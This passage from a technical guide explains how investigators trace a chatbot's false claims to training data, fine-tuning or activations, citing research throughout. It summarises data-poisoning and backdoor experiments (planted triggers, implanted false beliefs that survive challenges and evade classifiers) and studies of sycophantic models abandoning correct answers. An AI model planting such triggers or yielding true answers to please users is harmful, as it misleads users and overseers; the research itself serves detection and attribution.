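Markers are also designed to exclude the model's memory, so the experiments can't show how a false page interacts with a falsehood the model learned in training. A page that repeats the Edison myth might have much more influence than one about red aircraft because the myth fits what the model learned, or it might have almost none because the model would give the same answer without it.

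A marker can't reveal the source of a rumor that is already circulating, because someone has to plant the marker before the answer appears. For such rumors, the investigator has to rely on accidental markers such as misprints, odd phrases and wrong numbers.

A marker also loses value over time. Once other sites had covered Germain's hot-dog hoax, for example, newer models could have learned it from training. Before reusing an old marker, the investigator should search the web for it again and ask the current model about it with search off.

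## Looking for the claim in the pretraining data

If a model keeps making the same specific false claim with search off, the next place to look is its pretraining data. An investigator may find three kinds of evidence there, each stronger than the last.

| Finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The claim is in the training data | The model may have learned nothing from it |
| The model can complete the claim's exact wording | It may never give the claim as an answer |
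| Training on the text makes the claim more likely | The test usually has to use a smaller or different model |

The first finding is weak evidence because trillions of words of web text contain most popular falsehoods, along with many pages that refute them. The second shows that the wording left a trace in the weights, but a model can also learn a rumor's wording from fact-checks that quote it. Only the third shows that changing the source changes how likely the model is to make the claim.

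### Searching the corpus

A search engine called infini-gram can find any phrase in trillions of words of training text. It treats the whole corpus as one long string and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Every copy of "Edison invented the light bulb" is therefore in one block of the list, and the length of the block is the number of copies. Infini-gram finds the block by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

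That is roughly the amount of text behind OLMo 2 32B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses infini-gram to compare an answer with all of this text. For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that appears verbatim in the data. It keeps the longest and rarest runs, about one for every 20 tokens, and shows up to ten documents containing each. Tracing an average answer takes 4.5 seconds.

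*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes a false claim by OLMo 2 13B, which gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023 although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in examples used after pretraining, and Ai2 removed such dates from the corresponding data for the 32B model. The match made those examples the likely source, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat matches as causes.

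Searches for exact wording also miss paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. An investigator who searches for "Edison invented the light bulb" should also try "the light bulb, invented by Edison" and other phrasings.

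Short or common phrases cause the opposite problem. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) used infini-gram to search OLMo 2's training data for questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test. They found 24% of the questions, but some matches were meaningless, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

Their results also show why a match in the training data is weak evidence of a cause. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the questions they found there than on the rest, which looks like an effect of having seen them. But Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with different training data, scored 8.4 points higher on the same questions. Llama may have seen them too, or they may be easier.

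Counting the matches doesn't help much. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often phrases from questions and answers appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens of pretraining data for RedPajama, an open model. For general-knowledge questions, the counts for the question's phrases distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Answers that were very common in the data were often wrong.

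### Testing for memorized wording

An investigator can test for memorization without access to the training data. With search off, they give the model the first half of a sentence and check whether it produces the second half. The second half has to be hard to guess. Many people could complete "Thomas Edison invented the light", so a model's ability to complete it doesn't show that any particular page was in its training data.

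The investigator therefore needs control sentences in the same style that can't have been in the model's training data, such as ones published after its training cutoff. Suppose a model completes 14 of 200 sentences from a suspected campaign and 3 of 200 controls. A gap this wide would occur by chance about once in 100 tries, so the training data probably included at least some of the campaign's wording.

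A failed test proves little, because models memorize only a small part of their training data, mostly text that appears many times. A model can also learn a claim from a hundred differently worded pages without memorizing any of them. The investigator should again count refusals separately.

### Influence functions

Since retraining a model without each document in turn is too expensive, researchers use influence functions to estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula, which for a training document *d* and an answer *a* is

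influence(*d*, *a*) = ∇L(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

L is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss on the training data curves as the weights change. A positive score means removing the document should make the answer less likely.

In an imaginary model with only two weights, the answer's gradient is (2, 1), document A's is (1, 0) and document B's is (0, 3). Without H, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and B scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, so B looks more important. But if the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 6 along the second, changing the second weight would spoil many other predictions, so a single document can't move it far. Dividing by the curvature leaves A's score at 2 and lowers B's to 3 / 6 = 0.5, which reverses the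 ranking.

A real Hessian is far too big to calculate. For a model with 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations:

- **GradSim** leaves out the curvature and compares the gradients directly.
- **TrackStar** estimates the curvature in separate blocks, from the gradients of the training documents and the questions.
- **K-FAC** breaks the Hessian for each layer of the model into two much smaller matrices.

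TrackStar is practical for fairly large models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and scored candidates from a pretraining set of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. Commercial models have far more training data.

The formula also has theoretical problems. It holds only if training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would lower the loss, and developers usually stop before that. Like leave-one-out, it estimates the effect of removing one document at a time, so it can miss documents that matter only as a group.

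### How often the top-ranked documents are the cause

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the three approximations by retraining small models. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another on the same texts without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. They then took the facts that only the first model knew and checked whether the influence scores led back to the sentences that mentioned both halves.

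At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences did so for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. The ranking covered only the relevant sentences and a sample of five million others, so a search of a whole corpus might do worse.

Some of the other highly ranked sentences may still have been relevant. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half of the fact. A sentence about Warsaw that doesn't mention Poland can still make "Warsaw" a more likely answer. But others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because they were so short.

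The Wikipedia model got about 660 of the facts right, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 400 of them right. The second model may have inferred some from related facts, guessed others, or learned them from sentences that the filter missed. An investigator who removes every known copy of a false claim and retrains the model may therefore still get the false claim from it.

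In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) propose a form of retraining that takes less compute, for models with published checkpoints. The researcher goes back to a checkpoint, edits the relevant documents in the next batch of training data, repeats that part of the training and compares the new checkpoint with the original. They too conclude that current ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model learns.

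The influence scores can be improved. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* used a model fine-tuned on invented facts, so the right documents were known. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time, but when 50 documents did, TRAK found less than 10% of them.

Part of the problem is the usual loss for a word, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Its gradient equals (1 − *p*) times the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds, −log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. If the model predicts "Edison" with a probability of 0.99, the usual loss gives that word only 1% of the weight that the negative log-odds would. The standard method therefore gives almost no weight to the words that state a well-learned falsehood.

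Switching to log-odds helped in a retraining test on another set of facts. Removing TRAK's top-ranked documents and retraining lowered the model's factual accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46% when the researchers switched to log-odds and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring words.

*DATE-LM* (2025) comes closer to tracing a false claim. The researchers corrupted training examples by replacing one name with another, such as Italy with Canada, so that the model gave false answers. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each name and retraining made the false answers less common. But the planted errors were few and distinct, unlike a myth repeated across the web. The scores may predict little in larger and messier data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which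 they corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

An investigator can use a list of top-ranked documents to decide which to read or remove first, but would still have to retrain a model to show that those documents caused the claim.

### Chinese state media, from corpus to answer

*State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, is the most complete attempt to follow a government's messages from training data to chatbot answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues combined all three grades of evidence in six studies, five of them about China. They measured how favorable the answers were to governments, not whether the answers were false.

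**Study 1** looked for state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text made from Common Crawl. The researchers took 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They searched about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for five-word sequences shared with these articles, and 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the matching text in the data.

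The researchers point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. But that figure compares copied text from any site with only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

Study 2 tested memorization because OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text. They gave commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and counted it as memorized if the model's ending nearly copied the original. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The state phrases were also less predictable by the researchers' measure, so the result isn't explained by their being easier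 to guess. The models had probably seen this wording in training, but the test can't show where they saw it or whether it affected their answers to questions.

**Study 3** tested the effect of training. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web text. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favorable answer than the base model almost 80% of the time (an even split would be 50%).

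All three sets made the answers more favorable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. Without the other two sets, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the scripts from the effect of Chinese text in general. When they asked "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese, the base model and the one trained on web text answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

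This is the strongest evidence of the six that the text can cause a change, but the situation was unusual. The model was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more effect, and its training data included little other Chinese text. A commercial model's training data would mix the articles with a vast number of other documents.

Studies 4 and 5 looked for the same pattern in commercial models. If Chinese state media affects a model mainly through Chinese text, answers to Chinese questions should be more favorable to the government than answers to the same questions in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, both shown in the same language, and chose the one from the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Study 5 found the same pattern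 with questions from real users.

**Study 6** covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. If a country had little press freedom, the models tended to describe its government more favorably in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and these countries differ from others in many ways. But the pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it wasn't just that some languages produce more positive answers.

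Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and that influence through training data is the best explanation for all six results. They also repeated three of the studies with newer models. The case is persuasive for a general bias, but someone tracing a particular falsehood would need to count how often the claim appears instead of measuring favorability. They would also need to turn search off when testing a current chatbot, because a question in Chinese is likely to bring back Chinese pages.

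### How little text can be enough

Researchers can also plant text in the training data and see what the model learns. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

This doesn't mean that 250 web pages can make a model repeat a false claim, because the trigger was a rare phrase and nothing else in the training data taught the model to respond to it differently. By contrast, a page that credits Edison alone competes with every accurate history of the light bulb. In a more relevant 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers replaced a tiny share of a training set with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to make medical errors.

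Godey and colleagues planted triggers in Gaperon, a family of open French and English models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. One sequence of three Latin words was meant to make the model switch from English to French, and another to German. The training data contained 25,600 examples of each trigger, each used once.

| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
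| Gaperon 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The trigger words made up at most 0.00005% of the training text. A text's share of a corpus is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will learn from it. But 25,600 examples is about a hundred times as many as in the Anthropic experiment, so these results don't show that 250 would be enough at this scale.

The Gaperon team also planted 130 entries about fictional people, events and other things, taken from an earlier study. These are much closer to false claims than a trigger is, but the team left the experiments on them for later and didn't report how many the models learned. Because the models and data are public, anyone can now run those experiments. A researcher could use the entries, like the markers in planted web pages, to test how often a fact must appear before a model repeats it and whether the influence methods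 lead back to the right documents.

### When the training data is secret

The developers of most leading chatbots don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it or calculate influence scores. Outsiders can still run several indirect tests, which are more convincing together.

The investigator can search a public corpus such as CulturaX for the claim. If the claim appears there on many sites, the developer's training data probably contains it too. If it doesn't appear, the developer may still have it from another crawl, a licensed archive or a different version of a page in the corpus.

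The next test is prefix completion on the commercial model itself. The tester gives the model the openings of distinctive sentences from the suspected pages, along with matched controls, and compares how accurately it completes each set. Clearly better completion of the suspected sentences is the best evidence an outsider can get that the model saw the text. Asking about the claim in several languages also helps. If a rumor circulated only in Polish and the model repeats it mainly in Polish, Polish training text is a likely source, though the model may also just be less accurate in Polish.

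With more time and money, the investigator can copy the design of Study 3. They would take an open model that doesn't make the claim, train one copy on the suspected pages and another on similar pages without the claim, and ask both the same questions with search off. If only the first copy makes the claim, a model can learn it from those pages. The evidence would be stronger if the pages were mixed into a lot of ordinary text, including pages that contradict them, since a commercial model would have been trained on them that way. Even then, the experiment shows that the commercial model could have learned the claim from the pages, but only its developer can check whether they were in the training data.

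## Comparing model versions to find what fine-tuning added

A false claim that a chatbot makes with search off may have entered its weights during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Someone with checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can find out by asking each one the same question. Because the developer has already done the training, this takes less work than the test by Waight and colleagues, who had to train new versions of a model.

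The earliest checkpoint to test is the *base model*, which has had only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example questions and answers, followed by preference training on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

### Testing each checkpoint

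The investigator turns search off, removes any system prompt and records how likely each checkpoint is to give the false answer and how likely it is to give the true one. As in the document tests, they can read word probabilities or repeat the question and count the answers.

A base model hasn't learned to hold a conversation, so it needs a text to complete, such as "Question: In what year did Edison make his first successful lamp? Answer:". Its answers may still be odd. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, had to discard responses in which base models made up further questions. A change of format could also look like an effect of training, so it's best to try both the completion format and the chat format on every checkpoint. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this with 13 checkpoints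 and found that the chat format neither created nor removed the behavior they were studying.

Testing one prompt isn't enough to establish that a base model doesn't make a claim. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question after ten different sets of four examples. For each set, they collected the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. An investigator can test for a false claim in the same way, by counting the answers that make it.

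Many companies fine-tune a model by training an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Switching the adapter off restores the earlier model. If the false claim then disappears, something in the adapter's training brought it out. Turning the adapter down only partway can be misleading. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained an adapter that made a model choose aggressive treatment for young patients. The bias was as common at 80% strength as at full strength, and it fell below the researchers' threshold only at 60% or less.

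### An example with three checkpoints

Suppose a museum has fine-tuned an open chat model, and its chatbot now makes two mistakes. It dates Edison's first successful lamp to 1897 instead of 1879, and says he first showed it to the public in Newark instead of Menlo Park. The figures below are invented. The odds are the probability of the false answer divided by that of the true one.

| Model | 1897 (false) | 1879 (true) | Odds | Newark (false) | Menlo Park (true) | Odds |
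|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| Chat model | 1% | 80% | 0.0125 | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| Museum's version | 72% | 18% | 4 | 66% | 22% | 3 |

Both false answers become much more common after the museum's fine-tuning, but only the first is new. The odds of 1897 against 1879 rise by a factor of 320, so the fine-tuning changed which year the model favors. The odds for Newark don't change. The base model already favored Newark, but the chat model usually declined to answer. The museum's fine-tuning made the model answer again, which exposed a claim it had learned in pretraining, so removing pages about Newark from the museum's data wouldn't help.

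Real odds are rarely this stable, because fine-tuning tends to make models more certain of whatever they already prefer. Yao and colleagues measured each model's lead on a multiple-choice question as the logarithm of the odds between its answer and the runner-up. Fine-tuning multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. If it multiplied Newark's lead by 5, the odds would go from 3 to 3⁵ = 243, even if the museum's data never mentioned Newark. A reversal is therefore better evidence than a rise that fine-tuning added a claim. 1897 is an example of a reversal, because the true answer was ahead before the museum's training and the false one was ahead afterwards.

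### Telling a claim from a habit

Control prompts can separate a claim the model has learned from a habit of agreeing or of always giving an answer. The investigator puts each of these to every checkpoint:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "In what year did Edison make his first successful lamp?" | Whether the model makes the claim without a hint |
| The same question after "One possible answer is 1897" | Whether seeing the year is enough |
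| The same question after "I think it was 1897" | Whether the model follows the user's suggestion |
| The same question after "I think it was 1886" | Whether it follows any wrong suggestion |
| "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," after a correct answer | Whether it abandons the truth when the user offers no alternative |
| A question about a lamp that never existed | Whether it makes up an answer instead of declining |

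If a checkpoint accepts 1886 as readily as 1897, it tends to agree with leading questions, so its answers to them are not evidence that it learned 1897. If it rejects 1886 but gives 1897 when asked the neutral question, it has probably learned the claim. The second prompt is necessary because words in a prompt can influence the answer even if nobody endorses them. In tests by Yao and colleagues, merely mentioning a wrong option had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor.

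They also found that different kinds of agreement appear at different stages of training. The base models already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested before the question. But when a user objected to a correct answer without offering another, the base models mostly kept it, while the released versions often dropped it. The released versions dropped even the answers they had been most certain of in 6% to 52% of cases. An investigator who tests only one of these prompts could therefore blame the wrong stage.

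Preference training is often suspected of making models agree with users more, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, but the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of agreement on three families of open models, and preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. For OLMo 3 7B, the share of correct answers that the model gave up under pressure rose from 60.5% to 63.8%. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger increase at the same stage of OLMo 3 7B, from 12% to 32%, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

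The prompts may explain the difference. Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", while Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate arguments, which may already have worked on the earlier checkpoint. Both teams found slightly less caving in another open model, Tülu 3, after preference training. The effect depends on the model and the prompt, so the investigator has to measure it.

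Comparisons of models' internal workings also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes habits more than stored facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B stored facts in almost the same places but represented refusal differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two versions. The parts that retrieve an answer had nearly identical effects in both, while the parts that carry the user's stated opinion had more than twice the effect in the chat version. These results describe typical chat training, and a company can still deliberately teach a model new facts.

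### Errors that the new data doesn't contain

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues found that a Google model, PaLM 2-S, learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and made more mistakes on other questions as it learned them. After 50 passes through a set of unfamiliar facts, it answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 40.0% after the same training on facts it knew well.

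Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it wrong about old ones, apparently because the new names interfere with similar names already in the weights. A model that learns that Bergadena, an invented place, is in Greece may start to put Milan there too. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names and others with random codes for names. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. Another explanation was that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, but then both sets should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

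A reversal in the odds therefore shows that fine-tuning changed the answer, but not that the fine-tuning data contained the false claim. In the museum's case, the data might correctly date another inventor's lamp to 1897. The investigator should search the data for the claim and then for similar names paired with the same wrong answer. If the model also misstates many related facts that it used to get right, interference is the more likely cause.

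In another of their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points. The drop was about 2 points when the researchers penalized the model for drifting from an earlier copy's predictions.

### False beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

Researchers can also implant a false claim on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on AI-written news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. For each claim, they used 40,000 of these documents along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One set of documents gave the usual temperature for baking cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F.

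The resulting models did more than repeat the claims. They used them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough calculations that the claims affected only indirectly. Most of the claims also survived direct challenges:

- The researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. This only slightly reduced the share of answers that agreed with the false claim.
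- In four-turn debates, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions, but the models usually held their position and sometimes tried to persuade Claude.
- Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test with Qwen3-32B.

For comparison, the researchers also tried direct edits to the weights, which worked poorly throughout, and putting the same falsehoods in a system prompt. The model used the prompted falsehoods at first but often gave them up when challenged. An investigator who can't see the system prompt can therefore argue with the chatbot. If it defends a false claim against good arguments, the claim is more likely to be in its weights.

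If the chatbot drops the claim when challenged, the claim could still be in the weights. Models gave up claims that contradicted basic science more easily, and whether they accepted a claim depended on the question. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that implanting a belief sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible. A tendency to agree with users would also make a chatbot drop a claim it had learned.

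Slocum and colleagues then looked for differences between implanted claims and ordinary knowledge in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter classifier, which searched for any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, identified most of the falsehoods. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's training cutoff, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. This kind of classifier therefore can't rule out fine-tuning as the source of a plausible claim. Detection also doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as doubtful, because the classifier may have picked up on the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

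### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

If the investigator has the model from before and after fine-tuning but not the fine-tuning data, comparing the two versions' activations may reveal what the data was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects, 20 of them on false facts. They ran the earlier and later versions on 10,000 unrelated texts, averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, and translated this difference into words. For one model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations as it wrote also made it bring up the subject in unrelated answers.

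An AI agent with these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after asking at most five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, after up to 50 questions. Specific details were harder to find, and even the agent with the results found most of them for only 30% of the models. An investigator using this method might therefore learn that a chatbot's fine-tuning was about baking, but often not that it included the figure of 450°F.

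The researchers could still read the traces when they compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model, so an investigator may not need the version from just before the narrow training. But ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Mixing in unrelated text made the traces much fainter, and when half the training text was unrelated, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small model, even a little unrelated text also made the false facts less firmly established.

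Later work found that some narrow training leaves almost no trace even without mixing. Wang and colleagues trained models on biased medical answers and scored them on a scale where 1 meant that no words related to the training could be read from the activations. Without any unrelated data, the models scored at least 0.989. Models trained on the false baking documents scored only about 0.75 to 0.78, so how much trace remains depends on the kind of training.

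They also found that mixing in chat data can leave a different kind of trace by changing how the model writes. With one such dataset, bullet-point lists appeared in 11.1% of the model's written reasoning, up from 1.5%. Readable traces of a subject are thus good evidence of narrow fine-tuning on it, but a developer who adds a few false examples to a large, varied dataset may leave none.

### Hosted models and inherited claims

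For most leading chatbots, outsiders can't make these comparisons because the developers don't release the base models or intermediate checkpoints. Even published weights may not be enough. Yang and colleagues point out that they could not have done their study with only the final version of each model. An older version of a hosted chatbot is a poor substitute, since its pretraining may also have been different. A company that has fine-tuned a hosted model can ask it and the version it started from the same questions and count the answers, if the provider still offers that earlier version. Everyone else can use the control prompts to look for habits in the released model, but not to find out when it acquired them.

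Many developers also train models on answers written by other models, a practice called distillation when the aim is to copy the other model's abilities. A false claim in those answers can end up in the new model even if it appears nowhere else in the training data. To test for this, the investigator asks the *teacher*, the model that wrote the answers, the same neutral question. If the teacher and the new model make the same unusual mistake but the new model's base version doesn't, the new model may have inherited it from the teacher. Finding the mistake in the teacher's answers in the training data would be stronger evidence. The teacher may have read the claim on a web page while writing those answers, in which case a retrieval error has become part of the new model's weights.

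A model can pick up another model's habits from training data that contains no visible example of them. OLMo 3's preference training used roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. In 125,000 of them, the answer labeled better came from Qwen3-32B and the one labeled worse came from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model gave up correct answers under pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, and it gave up 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, it gave up 0.6%.

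Yet they found no examples of this behavior in the data. A user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and in most of those the user was asking for an update. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes another search of OLMo 3's preference data, where removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs reduced the habit only slightly. Neither study shows that a particular false claim, such as a wrong date, can spread this way. But a habit of agreeing can make a model repeat users' false claims, and an investigator who searches the fine-tuning data for the habit's source may find nothing.

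## Activations and knowledge edits as evidence

If a model's weights are public, an investigator can examine its activations while it writes a false claim to find which parts of the network affect the answer. The investigator can also change the stored fact and ask the question again. Both methods can test explanations that comparing answers doesn't rule out. However, the methods work best on short, simple sentences, and a successful edit is easy to overinterpret.

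### Inside the network

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so they can copy a name from a retrieved page. Feed-forward layers process one token at a time and supply many of the associations learned in training, such as "Edison" after "light bulb". After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token.

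With a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion after an earlier layer to see which answer is ahead at that point. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used it on 31 open models. Their prompts gave a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. The false answer and the remembered one separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows when the model's preference becomes visible, but not which components produced it.

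### Activation patching

Activation patching tests for causes by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model has learned that Edison invented the light bulb, but a page in the prompt credits George Westinghouse, and the model gives Westinghouse as its answer. The investigator can test a single attention head in three steps:

1. Run the model with the page and save the output of every head.
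2. Replace Westinghouse's name with a meaningless token, run the model again and save those outputs too.
3. Repeat the first run, but give the chosen head its output from the second run and hold all the other heads at their original outputs.

If Westinghouse's lead over Edison falls from 60 percentage points to 45, the head contributed 15 points of it.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used this method on prompts that gave a false capital. In the middle and later layers they found "memory heads", which favored the answer from training, and "context heads", which favored the one in the prompt. They then removed heads by setting their output to zero. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing heads that worked against the remembered answer raised its share from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that worked against the prompt's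 answer raised that answer's share from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen with questions about capitals also affected answers on other subjects, though sometimes much less.

One of their experiments is relevant to cases where a page repeats a claim the model already learned in training. They gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it. The model chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time. But when the researchers blocked attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that the model was copying this answer from the agreeing statement instead of retrieving it from memory. The weights apparently influenced which statement it copied from. So if a page repeats a myth the model already holds, the model may copy the myth from the page, even though it would have given the same answer without the page.

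Later work found that the heads' roles are less fixed than their names suggest. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2B with false statements written as either single sentences or fluent paragraphs. Removing one head made the prompt's answer 13 points more likely with a single sentence and 17 points less likely with a paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way. The heads' effects were also not additive, since intervening on the three best heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 24%, but intervening on the ten best raised it only to 14%.

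An investigator therefore can't apply a published list of context heads to a new case. They have to patch with the exact prompt that produced the false claim, because the wording of a question can change whether the model answers from memory. In Qwen3-14B, Fouilhé and colleagues changed the share of remembered answers by at least 80 percentage points by switching between a plain question and a sentence that began "Of course".

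### What a model's account of its sources depends on

Patching can also show what happens when someone asks a model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Context or Knowledge*, using four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a factual question, let it answer, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

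Before asking the model about the source of its answer, the researchers altered its cache, the stored numbers that later tokens use to get information about earlier ones. In one test, they removed the document from the cache or replaced it with another, and none of the replies about the source changed. In the other, they kept the document but replaced the cached numbers for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every reply changed to match the other run. When the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2% to 100% of replies changed to match.

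The models' replies about where an answer came from therefore depended on a trace left while they were answering, not on rereading the document. The researchers also found a direction in this trace that affected the answers themselves. In the two smaller models, shifting the activations along this direction during answering switched 51% and 71% of answers from the document to memory, and 73% and 85% from memory to the document, against the prompt's instructions.

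This gives a model's account of its sources some basis but doesn't make it reliable, so asking the chatbot is still a poor test. The researchers kept only runs in which the first reply was the expected one, so they didn't measure how often models' accounts are right. The trace might also record that a relevant document was available, whether or not the model used it.

### Probes that predict the source

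A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. To train one to tell memory from context, they need answers whose source they already know. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built such a collection from Wikipedia in four steps:

1. They tested whether the model could produce a name without seeing the passage.
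2. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to rely on memory.
3. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it.
4. They recorded the activations as the model completed a sentence about the passage, and trained the probe to predict which kind of example it was.

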